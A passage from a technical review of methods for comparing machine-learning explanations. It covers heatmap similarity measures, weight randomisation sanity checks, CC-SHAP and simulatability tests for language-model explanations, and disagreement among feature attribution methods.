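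*m_A* and *m_B* are the average values in the window, *v_A* and *v_B* are the variances, *v_AB* is the covariance, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are small constants. *L* is close to 1 if the two windows have the same average. *S* is close to 1 if their high and low values fall in the same places and vary by the same amount. The software moves the window across the picture and averages the scores.

In SSIM, a window where both heatmaps are zero scores exactly 1, which can inflate the average. Suppose two heatmaps of a 100-by-100-pixel picture each mark one 10-by-10 block, and the blocks are in opposite corners. With 5-by-5 windows, 98% of the windows are empty in both heatmaps, so SSIM is about 0.98 even though IoU is 0.

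The correlation of histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) compares the edges in two heatmaps. It divides each heatmap into cells, records how strongly the values change in each direction within each cell, and correlates the two sets of records. Moving an edge within its cell has little effect on the score, but moving it the same distance into another cell lowers the score.

### Measures from eye-tracking research

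Researchers who predict where people will look in a picture compare a predicted heatmap with one of actual eye fixations. Amorim, Abreu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability*, applied ten of their measures to explanations. Three are especially common:

- Correlation is the Pearson correlation of the pixel values.
- The area under the curve (AUC) reduces the reference heatmap to a marked region. It is the chance that a random pixel inside the region has a higher value in the other heatmap than a random pixel outside it, with ties counting as half. A heatmap with no information scores 0.5.
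- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence treats both heatmaps as probability distributions that add up to one. With *Q* as the reference and *P* as the other heatmap, it is

$$KL = \sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{P_i}$$

KL divergence is 0 for identical heatmaps and infinite if *P* is zero at any pixel where *Q* is not. Software usually avoids infinite values by adding a small constant to *P*, but the size of the constant can then determine the result. For the square that moved two columns, a constant of 0.001 gives a divergence of about 5.5, and a constant of 0.000001 gives about 12.4.

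| Measure | No shift | 1 column | 2 columns | 4 columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | 1 | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Earth mover's distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Amorim and colleagues used the measures to compare heatmaps from eight explanation methods with those from ProtoPNet, a network that classifies an image by its resemblance to parts of training images and also produces a heatmap. They treated ProtoPNet's heatmaps as the correct answer for scans of lymph nodes. Averaged over all ten measures, SmoothGrad and occlusion (covering parts of the image and recording the drop in the score) came closest to ProtoPNet, and LIME and an older method, deconvolution, were the furthest away. But the eight methods explained different networks from ProtoPNet, so a faithful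 explanation of those networks could differ from ProtoPNet's heatmaps. ProtoPNet's heatmaps are also smooth and coarse, which Amorim and colleagues suggest may have favoured some methods.

### The weight randomisation test

High similarity can also count against an explanation method. If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the heatmap. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), and the test is still in use.

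"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input until no learned weights remained. For Inception v3, a classifier of photographs, this took 17 steps. Another version of the test randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. After each step, the paper measured how similar the new heatmap was to the original, using signed and unsigned rank correlation and, for photographs, SSIM and HOG correlation. It also trained networks on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, and compared their heatmaps with those from networks trained on the true labels.

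The results differed by method:

- Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that they pass.
- Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed when the weights were random. Neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies it by the Grad-CAM heatmap. In a network that estimates age from X-rays of bones, Guided Backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable heatmaps for trained and completely random weights.
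- Integrated Gradients and the product of gradient and input gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception had random weights, and unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and HOG correlation stayed high. Signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

The mixed result arises because both methods leave black pixels at zero regardless of the weights (for Integrated Gradients, when the baseline is black). If a white digit covers a fifth of a black picture, and the picture is multiplied by two unrelated sets of random positive and negative numbers, the two products have an unsigned rank correlation of about 0.98 and a signed one of about 0 (when tied pixels share their average rank). Adebayo and colleagues found in a similar experiment that the input's structure dominated, especially in pictures with few non-zero pixels.

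This also limits their check on chance levels. They compared three kinds of heatmap with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.005 of zero, but the noise covered the whole picture. Two unrelated heatmaps with the same empty background can score close to 1 on unsigned rank correlation or SSIM. This may be why Grad-CAM, which sets negative values to zero, kept one of the highest SSIM scores for Inception, along with the two methods that failed.

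### The comparison with edge detectors

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. It uses no network and no training data, so it can't explain a classification. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked very similar to some heatmaps, particularly those from Guided Backpropagation. The edges it marked also seemed relevant to the predicted class. A person would expect the evidence for "bird" to be at the bird's outline, and may take seeing that outline as confirmation that the network works sensibly.

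Adebayo and colleagues showed how edges can appear in a heatmap without any learning by analysing a network with a single 3-by-3 filter. The filter produces one value at each position, and the network sets negative values to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine values computed from that pixel are positive. In a uniform area the pattern of positive values is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, and the gradient changes with it, even if the filter is random. The analysis covers only this simple network, but they say a similar principle may apply to deeper ones.

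### Objections to the test

The first dispute was about the signs of the heatmap values. Binder and colleagues report that Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, repeated the test with signed values, and their method passed. In Integrated Gradients, a negative value means evidence against the class, so reversing a heatmap's signs changes its meaning. Someone who sees only the brightness of each pixel would miss the change.

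The similarity of two heatmaps also depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) created images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation marked the object that determined the label, and their heatmaps looked different from those of a random network, so Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the sanity check. In a photograph of a single bird, a trained network's heatmap and an edge detector may both mark the bird, so high similarity there is weaker evidence that a method ignores the network.

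Binder and colleagues raised a more basic problem with SSIM. If two heatmaps are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero on average and SSIM is close to its minimum. A random number generator would therefore score very well on the test. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so their good results may partly reflect noise rather than sensitivity to what the network has learned.

They also argue that a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should stay dark on the heatmap. Large signals from the lower layers also tend to remain influential. For example, a unit with random weights might receive two groups with the same number of signals, one group at least ten times as strong as the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive,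 the chance that the weak group contributes more is at most about 3%.

Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. The heatmap also barely changed, as it should if the network still behaves much as before.

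To check the randomisation test against another standard, they replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of each image with blurred copies and measured the drop in the network's score, averaging over 1,000 images. Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, though it had done worse than both under randomisation. Several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backwards through the network, also did better than those two methods. But blurring removes edges, so a heatmap of edges might do well here whatever the network had learned. Several of the paper's authors also helped to invent LRP, which scores poorly in the randomisation test.

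Binder and colleagues still accept that randomizing a network's weights should change an explanation. They recommend testing only whether it changes at all, and advise against ranking the methods that pass. Their argument about intact lower layers doesn't apply directly to the bone X-ray experiment, where every weight was random. Guided Backpropagation still gave almost the same picture there, which remains a good reason not to use it for finding faults in a network.

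### Revised tests and recent use

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two repairs in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) uses repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the result. Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure and instead records how much more complex the explanation becomes when all the weights are random. In an earlier version of the work, *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström (2023) reported that both made the test more reliable. Efficient MPRT avoids the bias of SSIM, but it no longer checks where the highlights are. If a method marked a different object after randomisation and its heatmap was no more complex, this test would register no change.

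Recent papers still measure similarity, and the result still depends on the measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG16, an older image network, and scored its heatmaps with three measures. Only SSIM detected the change, with values of about 0.45 to 0.56. The paper cites Binder's objections and treats the test as one diagnostic among several. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used unsigned rank and Pearson correlations on its own network and found greater similarity with Pearson. *Playing the network backward* (2026) measures changes in the paths through the network as well as in the heatmap's pixels, which can show whether the paths changed even if the heatmap did not. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reviews attribution methods and calls the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be useless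 for a practical task.

### Which heatmaps people see as similar

The largest of these studies of human judgement used predictions of eye fixations, not explanations of models. In *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2018) showed 16 people a reference heatmap and two others, and asked which of the two was more like the reference. Each person answered 8,400 questions about 400 images. On 79.5% of the questions, at least ten of the 16 people gave the same answer, so people's judgements have a good deal in common.

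Most measures predicted those judgements badly. On a set of 50 images, where guessing would be right half the time, the results were:

| Measure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Shuffled AUC | 71.6% |
| AUC | 56.5% |
| Correlation | 55.9% |
| KL divergence | 48.1% |
| Earth mover's distance | 47.9% |
| Neural network trained on people's answers | 88.8% |

Shuffled AUC takes its comparison pixels from places where people looked in other images, so marking the centre doesn't raise a heatmap's score. This may explain part of shuffled AUC's lead, because one of the seven heatmap sources always gave the same average map. That map was in six of the 21 pairs for each image, and people usually rejected it.

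The way the heatmaps were displayed may also have put earth mover's distance at a disadvantage. Xia and colleagues adjusted the brightness to make faint areas visible, which changes the share of the total that each area appears to hold. Participants said they looked mainly at whether the brightest and darkest regions overlapped, but also at the number, shape and compactness of the highlights. The study did not include SSIM or HOG correlation, so it doesn't show which of Adebayo's measures best matches what people see.

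Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, studied how people interpret explanations of a model. Participants saw an image and a heatmap and guessed which of two classes the network had chosen. Other participants drew the regions they thought mattered for each class. In one example, people who saw only the image expected the network to answer "toaster", while those who also saw the heatmap correctly chose "quill".

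Yang and colleagues predicted the guesses from the answers people gave without a heatmap and the cosine similarity between the heatmap and the average drawing for each class. In their formula, the support for a class falls exponentially as the similarity falls. Across 89 images, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the guesses. A version that summed the absolute differences between pixels did worse. One likely reason is that cosine similarity ignores the overall brightness of a heatmap, which may differ from that of the drawings. Cosine similarity would give 0 for two sharp squares that lie side by side, but averaging many people's drawings blurs their edges, so the experiment only weakly tested how the measure handles small shifts.

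## Comparing explanations of different kinds

The measures for lists and heatmaps work only when both explanations cover the same features or pixels. A heatmap, a sentence and a counterfactual share no such parts, so comparing them requires translating them into a common form. Researchers have tried four such forms: parts of the input, concepts, predictions of the model's behaviour, and amounts of information. Every translation loses some of the explanation's content, so a low similarity score may come from the translation rather than from a difference between the explanations.

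### Translation into parts of the input

The simplest way to compare a sentence with a feature attribution is to list the features that the sentence mentions. *NEURON* (2026), a system that explains clinical predictions in prose, measures how much of the top features' total attribution belongs to features mentioned in the text. In the refused loan application, the attributions were −10 for income, −8 for debt and +3 for years in the job, which add up to 21 points if the signs are ignored. The sentence "We refused because your income is low for the debts you carry" mentions income and debt, so it covers 18 of the 21 points, or 86%.

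Coverage ignores direction, so a sentence that blamed the refusal on the applicant's high income and small debts would also score 0.86. NEURON has a separate score for whether the text gets each required feature's name, value and direction right. Coverage also undervalues counterfactuals. The applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, a debt of £6,500 or twelve years in the job, but these three true statements score 0.48, 0.38 and 0.14.

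Large language models read running text, which has no ready-made list of features, and their explanations may not repeat any of its words. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, avoid interpreting the explanation at all. Their measure, CC-SHAP, compares the parts of the input that influenced the model's answer with those that influenced its explanation:

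1. Let the model answer a question. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer, compute the Shapley value of every input token, which is its contribution to the probability of that output token.
2. Let the model explain its answer, and do the same for each token of the explanation.
3. For each output token, divide the Shapley values by the sum of their absolute values, so that output tokens with different probabilities become comparable.
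4. Average the results over the answer's tokens to get one list, and over the explanation's tokens to get another.
5. Take the cosine similarity of the two lists.

If φ is the Shapley value of input token *j* for output token *t*, and the output has *T* tokens, the contribution of token *j* is

$$c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{CC-SHAP} = \cos(c^{\text{answer}}, c^{\text{explanation}})$$

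The score is a cosine similarity, so it ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two sets of contributions are unrelated. Suppose that income, debt and job tenure contribute 0.5, 0.4 and −0.1 to a refusal. The explanation has two tokens, to which the same inputs contribute (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and (0.4, 0, 0.6), for an average of (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). CC-SHAP is then 0.30, because the model relied on income and debt to answer but mostly on job tenure to write its explanation.

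This translation loses the meaning of the explanation, because "income decided it" and "income made no difference" could depend on the same input words to the same degree. The average also gives "because" as much weight as "income". The method only estimates the Shapley values, sampling 101 of about 10¹⁵ possible subsets for an input of 50 tokens.

### Results for language models and vision-language models

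Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models of the time on five tasks, with 100 examples each. These are the average scores on one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, when the model explained itself after answering:

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | 0.18 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 | 0.16 |
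| Falcon 40B | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Chat versions, which have extra training to follow instructions, generally scored higher, though not consistently among the Falcon models. Model size made no clear difference. All the scores are low. For a 30-token input, two unrelated lists typically have a cosine of about 0.18, positive or negative, on a single example, but an average over 100 examples would usually be within 0.04 of zero. Mistral's 0.18 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much closer to no relation than to a perfect match.

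A high score also does not show that a model is accurate. The highest average score on this task and two others was 0.35, for GPT-2 when it reasoned step by step about which of two sentences violates common sense. GPT-2 got 49% of those questions right, which is no better than guessing.

When Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the experiment, the models wrote a different explanation each time. As a result, scores varied a lot on older tests, which edit the input or the reasoning and check the output, but CC-SHAP scores varied little. Parcalabescu and Frank regard this stability as an advantage, but it also means that the content of an explanation has little effect on its CC-SHAP score.

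A year later, *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) applied CC-SHAP to four models that read pictures as well as text. It treated patches of the picture as extra input tokens, which puts words and image regions in a single list. On a benchmark where the model judges correct and altered captions, three models (BakLLaVA and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT) had negative scores, and the newest, mPLUG-Owl3, had a positive one. BakLLaVA and one LLaVA-NeXT model had positive scores when they answered open questions about pictures, so the sign depended on the task as well as the model. The negative scores arose partly because the picture influenced the explanations more than the answers.

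### Self-consistency and faithfulness

Several later papers class CC-SHAP as a measure of faithfulness, including *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) and *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026). Parcalabescu and Frank themselves reject that description and say that CC-SHAP, like the older tests, measures self-consistency, or whether a model's outputs fit together. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answers and explanations by separate internal routes that happen to match. They claim only that CC-SHAP gets closer to the model's workings than tests that compare outputs alone.

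Their comparison of tests supports this caution. On the sentence task, between 1% and 65% of Llama 2 7B's explanations passed, depending on the test, so the tests can't all be measuring the same property.

If self-consistency is measured with CC-SHAP, it is doubtful that faithfulness even requires it. Suppose a model ignores an applicant's postcode and truthfully explains, "I did not use the postcode." The postcode influenced the explanation but not the answer, so this faithful explanation would get a lower score than one that never mentioned the postcode.

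*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) applies consistency checks to only three kinds of explanation: counterfactuals, feature attributions and redactions (copies of the text with the important words blanked out). The results depended heavily on the model and the dataset. The paper also concludes that, since such checks cannot test free-form explanations, there is no reason to trust them more than the other three kinds.

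### Translation into concepts

When an explanation includes a picture and a text, the shared form for comparing them can be what they both refer to. Rodis and colleagues describe two scores of this kind and say that such measures are few and task-specific.

Concept accuracy evaluates explanations of video classifiers that pair a phrase, such as "using a pole", with a region of the video. It measures how much the region overlaps the concept's labelled position, using intersection over union (IoU), and compares this with the overlap for the other regions generated for the same video. Suppose the region for "using a pole" has an IoU of 0.6 with the pole's labelled position, while the region for "flipping" has an IoU of only 0.1. The region for "using a pole" is the better match, so the phrase and its region agree. The score requires someone to label where each concept appears, and it cannot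 handle concepts without a location, such as "unusual" or "too fast". It also doesn't test whether the classifier used the pole.

The complementarity score comes from *Learning to Explain with Complemental Examples* (2018), whose system explains an image classification with a short phrase and a set of example pictures. A second network, the reasoner, learns to infer the class from these explanations. The test uses several explanations about the same type of attribute, such as "red beak" and "yellow beak", each with its own pictures. The reasoner receives each set of pictures with each phrase in turn. The score is the fraction of picture sets for which the set's own phrase makes the reasoner most confident of the class that the original model predicted.

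With *M* explanations, random matching would score 1/*M*. On both of the paper's datasets, the system beat a baseline that used the same pictures for every phrase. Despite its name, the score measures whether the pictures identify the phrase, not whether they add information to it, so pictures showing only red beaks could score perfectly with the phrase "red beak".

### Translation into predictions

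An explanation of any kind should help a reader predict what the model will do with other inputs, a property called simulatability. Two explanations can therefore count as similar if they lead readers to the same predictions.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, developed a test of it for free-form text. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The researchers had language models write ten new questions for each explanation of a yes/no answer, and three people judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. They dropped questions for which it implied none. Precision is the fraction of the remaining questions *C* on which the reader's prediction *h*(*x*) matches the model's actual answer *M*(*x*):

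$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} \mathbf{1}[h(x) = M(x)]$$

A separate measure, generality, is one minus the average similarity of the questions in *C*, so explanations that cover more varied cases score higher.

In 2023, precision on the yes/no questions was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, where guessing would give about 50%. For example, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people there do not commonly eat pork, but then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find. People's ratings of how convincing an explanation was were almost uncorrelated with its precision (0.02, compared with 0.38 between different people's ratings).

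Precision compares an explanation with the model. To compare two explanations directly, one can count how often their readers make the same prediction. This rate of agreement can differ considerably from the precision of either explanation. If two explanations each have a precision of 80% on the same yes/no questions, their readers could agree on anywhere from 60% to 100% of them, depending on how many mistakes they share.

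Readers also bring knowledge of their own, and two people might agree without reading any explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, handle this by having a reader predict twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Their reader was a language model, GPT-5-mini. It saw a passage, a question and another model's answer, and predicted that model's answer to a different question about the same passage. They tested 1,204 pairs of questions. For Llama-3-8B, the explanations changed the share of exactly correct predictions as follows:

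| Explanation | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | +16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words, in a template | +8.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | +3.2 |
| Attribution rewritten by another language model | +1.7 |
| Most influential word, in a template | −0.3 |

This translation puts feature attributions and free-form reasoning on one scale more directly than any of the others. But much of the gain comes from information about the task, not about the model. When the reader used Llama's reasoning to predict the answers of the other two models in the study, the average gain was still 18.2 points. Only the remaining 6 points or so can be specific to Llama. Two explanations could therefore lead to the same predictions because both help the reader answer the question, even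 if neither describes the model.

Two other 2026 papers also find that explanations help, but interpret the help differently. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations corrected between 11% and 36.5% of predictors' errors, and takes this as evidence that the explanations contain information about how models decide. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses human readers as well as language models, and treats simulatability as a measure of usefulness. The second interpretation is safer when the only evidence is that predictions improved, because so much of Llama's reasoning carried over to other models.

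### Information measures

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) recommends pairing explanations that overlap only a little. In its example, each explanation corrects the likely misreading of the other. A feature attribution shows cholesterol as the largest contributor to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack, and the patient may wrongly conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual might instead suggest lowering blood pressure and exercising more, which could mislead the patient into thinking that cholesterol matters less.

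They define three quantities. Information richness, *H*(*X*), is the amount of understandable information in explanation *X*. Mutual information, *I*(*X*;*Y*), is the amount that two explanations share. Information gain is what *Y* adds for someone who already has *X*:

$$IG(Y,X) = H(Y) - I(X;Y)$$

Xuan and colleagues argue that the mutual information between paired explanations should be low but not zero. They consider decision rules and counterfactuals too redundant to pair well, since both describe the feature values that determine an outcome. In their view, a counterfactual for one patient and a ranking of features across all patients have too little in common for a reader to connect them. They have not yet tested these judgements with users.

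The formulas also need a unit of information, and Xuan and colleagues suggest several, such as the length of the explanation or the number of features. The choice can change the result. The loan attribution includes three features, and the counterfactual about a £45,000 income involves one of them. If we count features, the counterfactual's information gain is 1 − 1 = 0. If we count separate facts, the gain is 1, because the required income appears only in the counterfactual.

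Mutual information in its standard statistical sense avoids this problem, but it needs many predictions. Let *X* be the top feature in each applicant's attribution and *Y* the feature that the counterfactual changes. Then

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

High mutual information between two explanations shows that they are related, but not that they agree. Suppose the top feature is income for half the applicants and debt for the other half. If the counterfactual always changes the top feature, mutual information is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if the counterfactual always changes the other feature, because each explanation still determines the other.

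### Errors from the translation

Hong and Roth's results show how large translation errors can be. The fixed template and the rewriting model started from the same attributions, but Llama gained 16.9 points with the template and only 1.7 with the rewritten version. The template quoted whole sentences from the passage, while the rewriting probably lost details that the reader needed. When Hong and Roth used DeepSeek-R1 as the reader instead, the rewritten version still added only 0.6 points. A researcher who tested only the rewritten version might have blamed the attribution method for the small gains.

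Human readers add errors of their own. In the study by Chen, Zhong and colleagues, a model compared average lifespans to explain why a monkey would not outlive a human. Some people thought this explanation implied an answer to whether turtles outlive sharks, and others did not. On the yes/no questions, people's agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a task about which of two replies people prefer, it was 0.27.

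*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations each time it is run on the same input, and argues that a single run is not enough to judge faithfulness. Asking for an explanation can itself make the model's predictions less accurate.

A useful control is to translate one explanation twice, with two readers or two rewriting models, and measure how similar the translations are. If two translations of the same sentence have a similarity of only 0.6, a score of 0.55 between that sentence and a heatmap is about as high as one could expect, though without the control it would look like substantial disagreement.

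### Contradictions and answers to different questions

Two explanations contradict each other if no model could make both true. They are complementary if both can be true and each contains something the other lacks. A similarity score does not distinguish these cases. In the heart attack example, the attribution and the counterfactual both include blood pressure and exercise. But a measure that compares only the attribution's top feature, cholesterol, with the features the counterfactual changes would give an overlap of zero, as it might if one explanation were wrong.

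Many apparent contradictions between explanations disappear when we state the question each one answers. The loan applicant's income, for example, scored −10 compared with the average applicant and +30 compared with a blank form. "We refused because of your income" and "we refused because of your debts" are also compatible, unless one is meant as the only reason.

Explanations that really contradict each other lead to opposite predictions for at least one input, so running the model on that input can settle the disagreement. A bank clerk who tells the applicant that no increase in income would have helped contradicts the counterfactual. With an income of £45,000, the bank's formula gives a score of 38, which is enough for the loan, so the clerk is wrong.

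Contradictions about images are harder to resolve. A heatmap may mark a dog's collar as unimportant while a written explanation gives the collar as the reason for the answer "pet". One way to test this is to cover the collar and run the network again. A large drop in the score is evidence against the heatmap, unless the patch itself caused the drop. If the score stays the same, the written explanation is probably wrong, although a leash elsewhere in the picture might have been enough to produce the same answer.

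## How far explanations of the same prediction differ, and why

Different explanation methods often give different feature attributions for the same model prediction. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem and measured it in 2022, using six similarity measures they based on interviews with data scientists. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values by regression), the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They tested six types of model, from logistic regression to the image network ResNet-18, all far smaller than current language models.

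### Tables, text and images

On COMPAS, which has seven features per defendant, Krishna and colleagues called disagreement non-trivial if a pair of methods scored below 0.75 on feature, rank or sign agreement. A pair would score 0.71 on feature agreement by chance, so 0.75 is a lenient threshold for that measure. It is a strict threshold for rank agreement, where chance gives only 0.14.

For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants. The test set had 1,198 defendants, so this doesn't show how common negative correlations were. Rank agreement also fell as *k* increased. Random lists have the same expected rank agreement at every *k*, so the fall suggests that the methods agreed more about the top feature than about the others.

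Rank agreement was lower on a German credit dataset with 20 features. Some of that drop is due to chance, since random rankings of 20 features have an average agreement of only 0.05. When the researchers added datasets with up to 128 features, overall disagreement did not change drastically.

The methods disagreed more on news texts. For the top 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Krishna and colleagues describe this as disagreement on over 90% of the top features, although a difference of one place in rank counts as disagreement. Feature agreement between the gradient and gradient times input was 0.61, compared with about 0.25 expected by chance. LIME had an average rank correlation of 0.27 with the other methods, and KernelSHAP had 0.11.

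The image results were much more extreme. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored superpixels (regions of a picture), while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may depend on how finely one divides the image. Their comparison can't establish this, because it changes the methods along with the features. LIME and KernelSHAP are also similar methods. A picture with five regions has only 32 combinations of regions to keep or remove, so the 100 altered copies that each method used could cover nearly all of them.

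### Later measurements

SHAP and LIME still disagree. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, compared them on a model that predicts loan defaults from 17 columns of data. For each method, they ranked the columns by average importance score over a sample of applicants. The two top-ten lists shared eight columns. Two random lists of ten would share 5.9 on average, and eight or more about one time in 19.

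The order of the columns was much less similar. Kendall's tau for the eight shared columns was 0.43, so the methods ordered 20 of the 28 pairs the same way. With so few columns, this is not statistically distinguishable from chance (*p* = 0.18). Tau also leaves out the biggest conflict, because LIME's top column, which records whether the applicant owns a home outright, came eleventh under SHAP and so was not among the eight.

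One possible reason the two rankings differ is that Pratama and Tseng used LIME's coefficients as importance scores. Suppose that owning a home changes any applicant's score by the same amount, and that one applicant in ten owns one. The coefficient is the full effect, but the average size of the Shapley value is only 18% of it, because most applicants are close to the average for home ownership. The rankings could therefore differ even if both methods measured the effect perfectly.

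Recent studies of language models have found both high and low agreement. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked models to explain their own decisions about whether two records describe the same thing. It compared the features a model scored highest in its attributions with those it changed in its counterfactuals. The overlap was low for ChatGPT-5 and especially Llama-3.1, and higher for Claude-4.6. The two explanations can differ without contradicting each other, since changing an important feature may not reverse a decision. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) used three attribution methods to select internal parts of two 8-billion-parameter models. The selections had a Jaccard similarity of 0.63 to 0.68, though one of the methods appears to be a consensus of others.

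*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compared 12 methods that score training documents and found high agreement within each of four families, such as those based on gradients or on shared words. Methods from different families were not reliable substitutes for one another.

### One function with five correct attributions

Methods can disagree without any of them making a mistake. Take a model with two inputs and the output

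$$f(x, y) = x^3 + 2y$$

At *x* = 1 and *y* = 2, the output is 5. The table gives exact attributions for this prediction.

| Method | *x* | *y* | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | *x* |
| SmoothGrad, with noise of standard deviation 1 | 6 | 2 | *x* |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 4 | *y* |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 4 | *y* |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 2) | 1 | 0 | *x* |

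The gradient gives the slope at the input, which is 3*x*² = 3 for *x* and 2 for *y*. SmoothGrad averages the slope over noisy copies of the input. Because the slope of *x*³ rises steeply away from zero, the average for *x* is 6, twice the gradient. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the average would be 3.03.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which ranks *y* first. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero uses the average slope of *x*³ between 0 and 1, which is 1, and its attributions add up to the output of 5. If the baseline has *y* = 2, *y* does not change between the baseline and the input, so its attribution is zero.

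The differences come from choices about whether to multiply by the input, which baseline to use, and where to measure the slope. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives a longer list of choices for attribution methods in general, which also includes the path from the baseline to the input and the rule for passing credit back through a network's layers.

### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient measures sensitivity, or how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients estimate contribution, or how much of the output is due to the feature's value. Koenen and Wright (2024) argue in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* that most of the disagreement comes from such differences in what methods measure, not from the quality of the explanations.

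They trained a network on 2,000 examples from a known formula:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \text{noise}$$

The gradient and SmoothGrad gave *X*₁, *X*₂ and *X*₄ an attribution of about 1 whatever their values were. That is the correct sensitivity, but it can't show whether *X*₂ was unusually high in a particular case. Gradient times input gave attributions that varied with the features' values, as contributions should.

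Krishna and colleagues' results on tabular data fit this account. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Pairs of one sensitivity method and one contribution method consistently agreed less.

The image results don't fit as well, because all the pairs of gradient-based methods disagreed strongly on pixels, including the two pairs that agreed on tabular data. Gradients in image networks are so noisy that the slope at one point may differ greatly from the average slope over nearby points. The choice of points at which a method measures the slope may therefore matter as much for images as the quantity the method is designed to measure.

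### Baselines

Koenen and Wright repeated the COMPAS comparison and found the same disagreement when they ranked the features for each defendant. When they instead correlated each feature's attributions across defendants, all the methods except the plain gradient ones agreed closely.

The loan formula from earlier, income − 2 × debt + 3 × years in job, shows how both results can be true. The attribution for income is income minus 40 when the baseline is the average applicant, and income itself when the baseline is a blank form. The two attributions are perfectly correlated across applicants because changing the baseline shifts every applicant's attribution by the same 40 points.

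For a single applicant, however, those 40 points can change a feature's rank as well as its sign. If the refused applicant had earned the average £40,000, income would contribute 0 points against the average applicant and rank last, but contribute +40 against a blank form and rank first. A bank can use either baseline to find which applicants' debts hurt them most, but an applicant who wants to know the main reason for a decision will get different answers depending on the baseline.

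### Neighbourhoods

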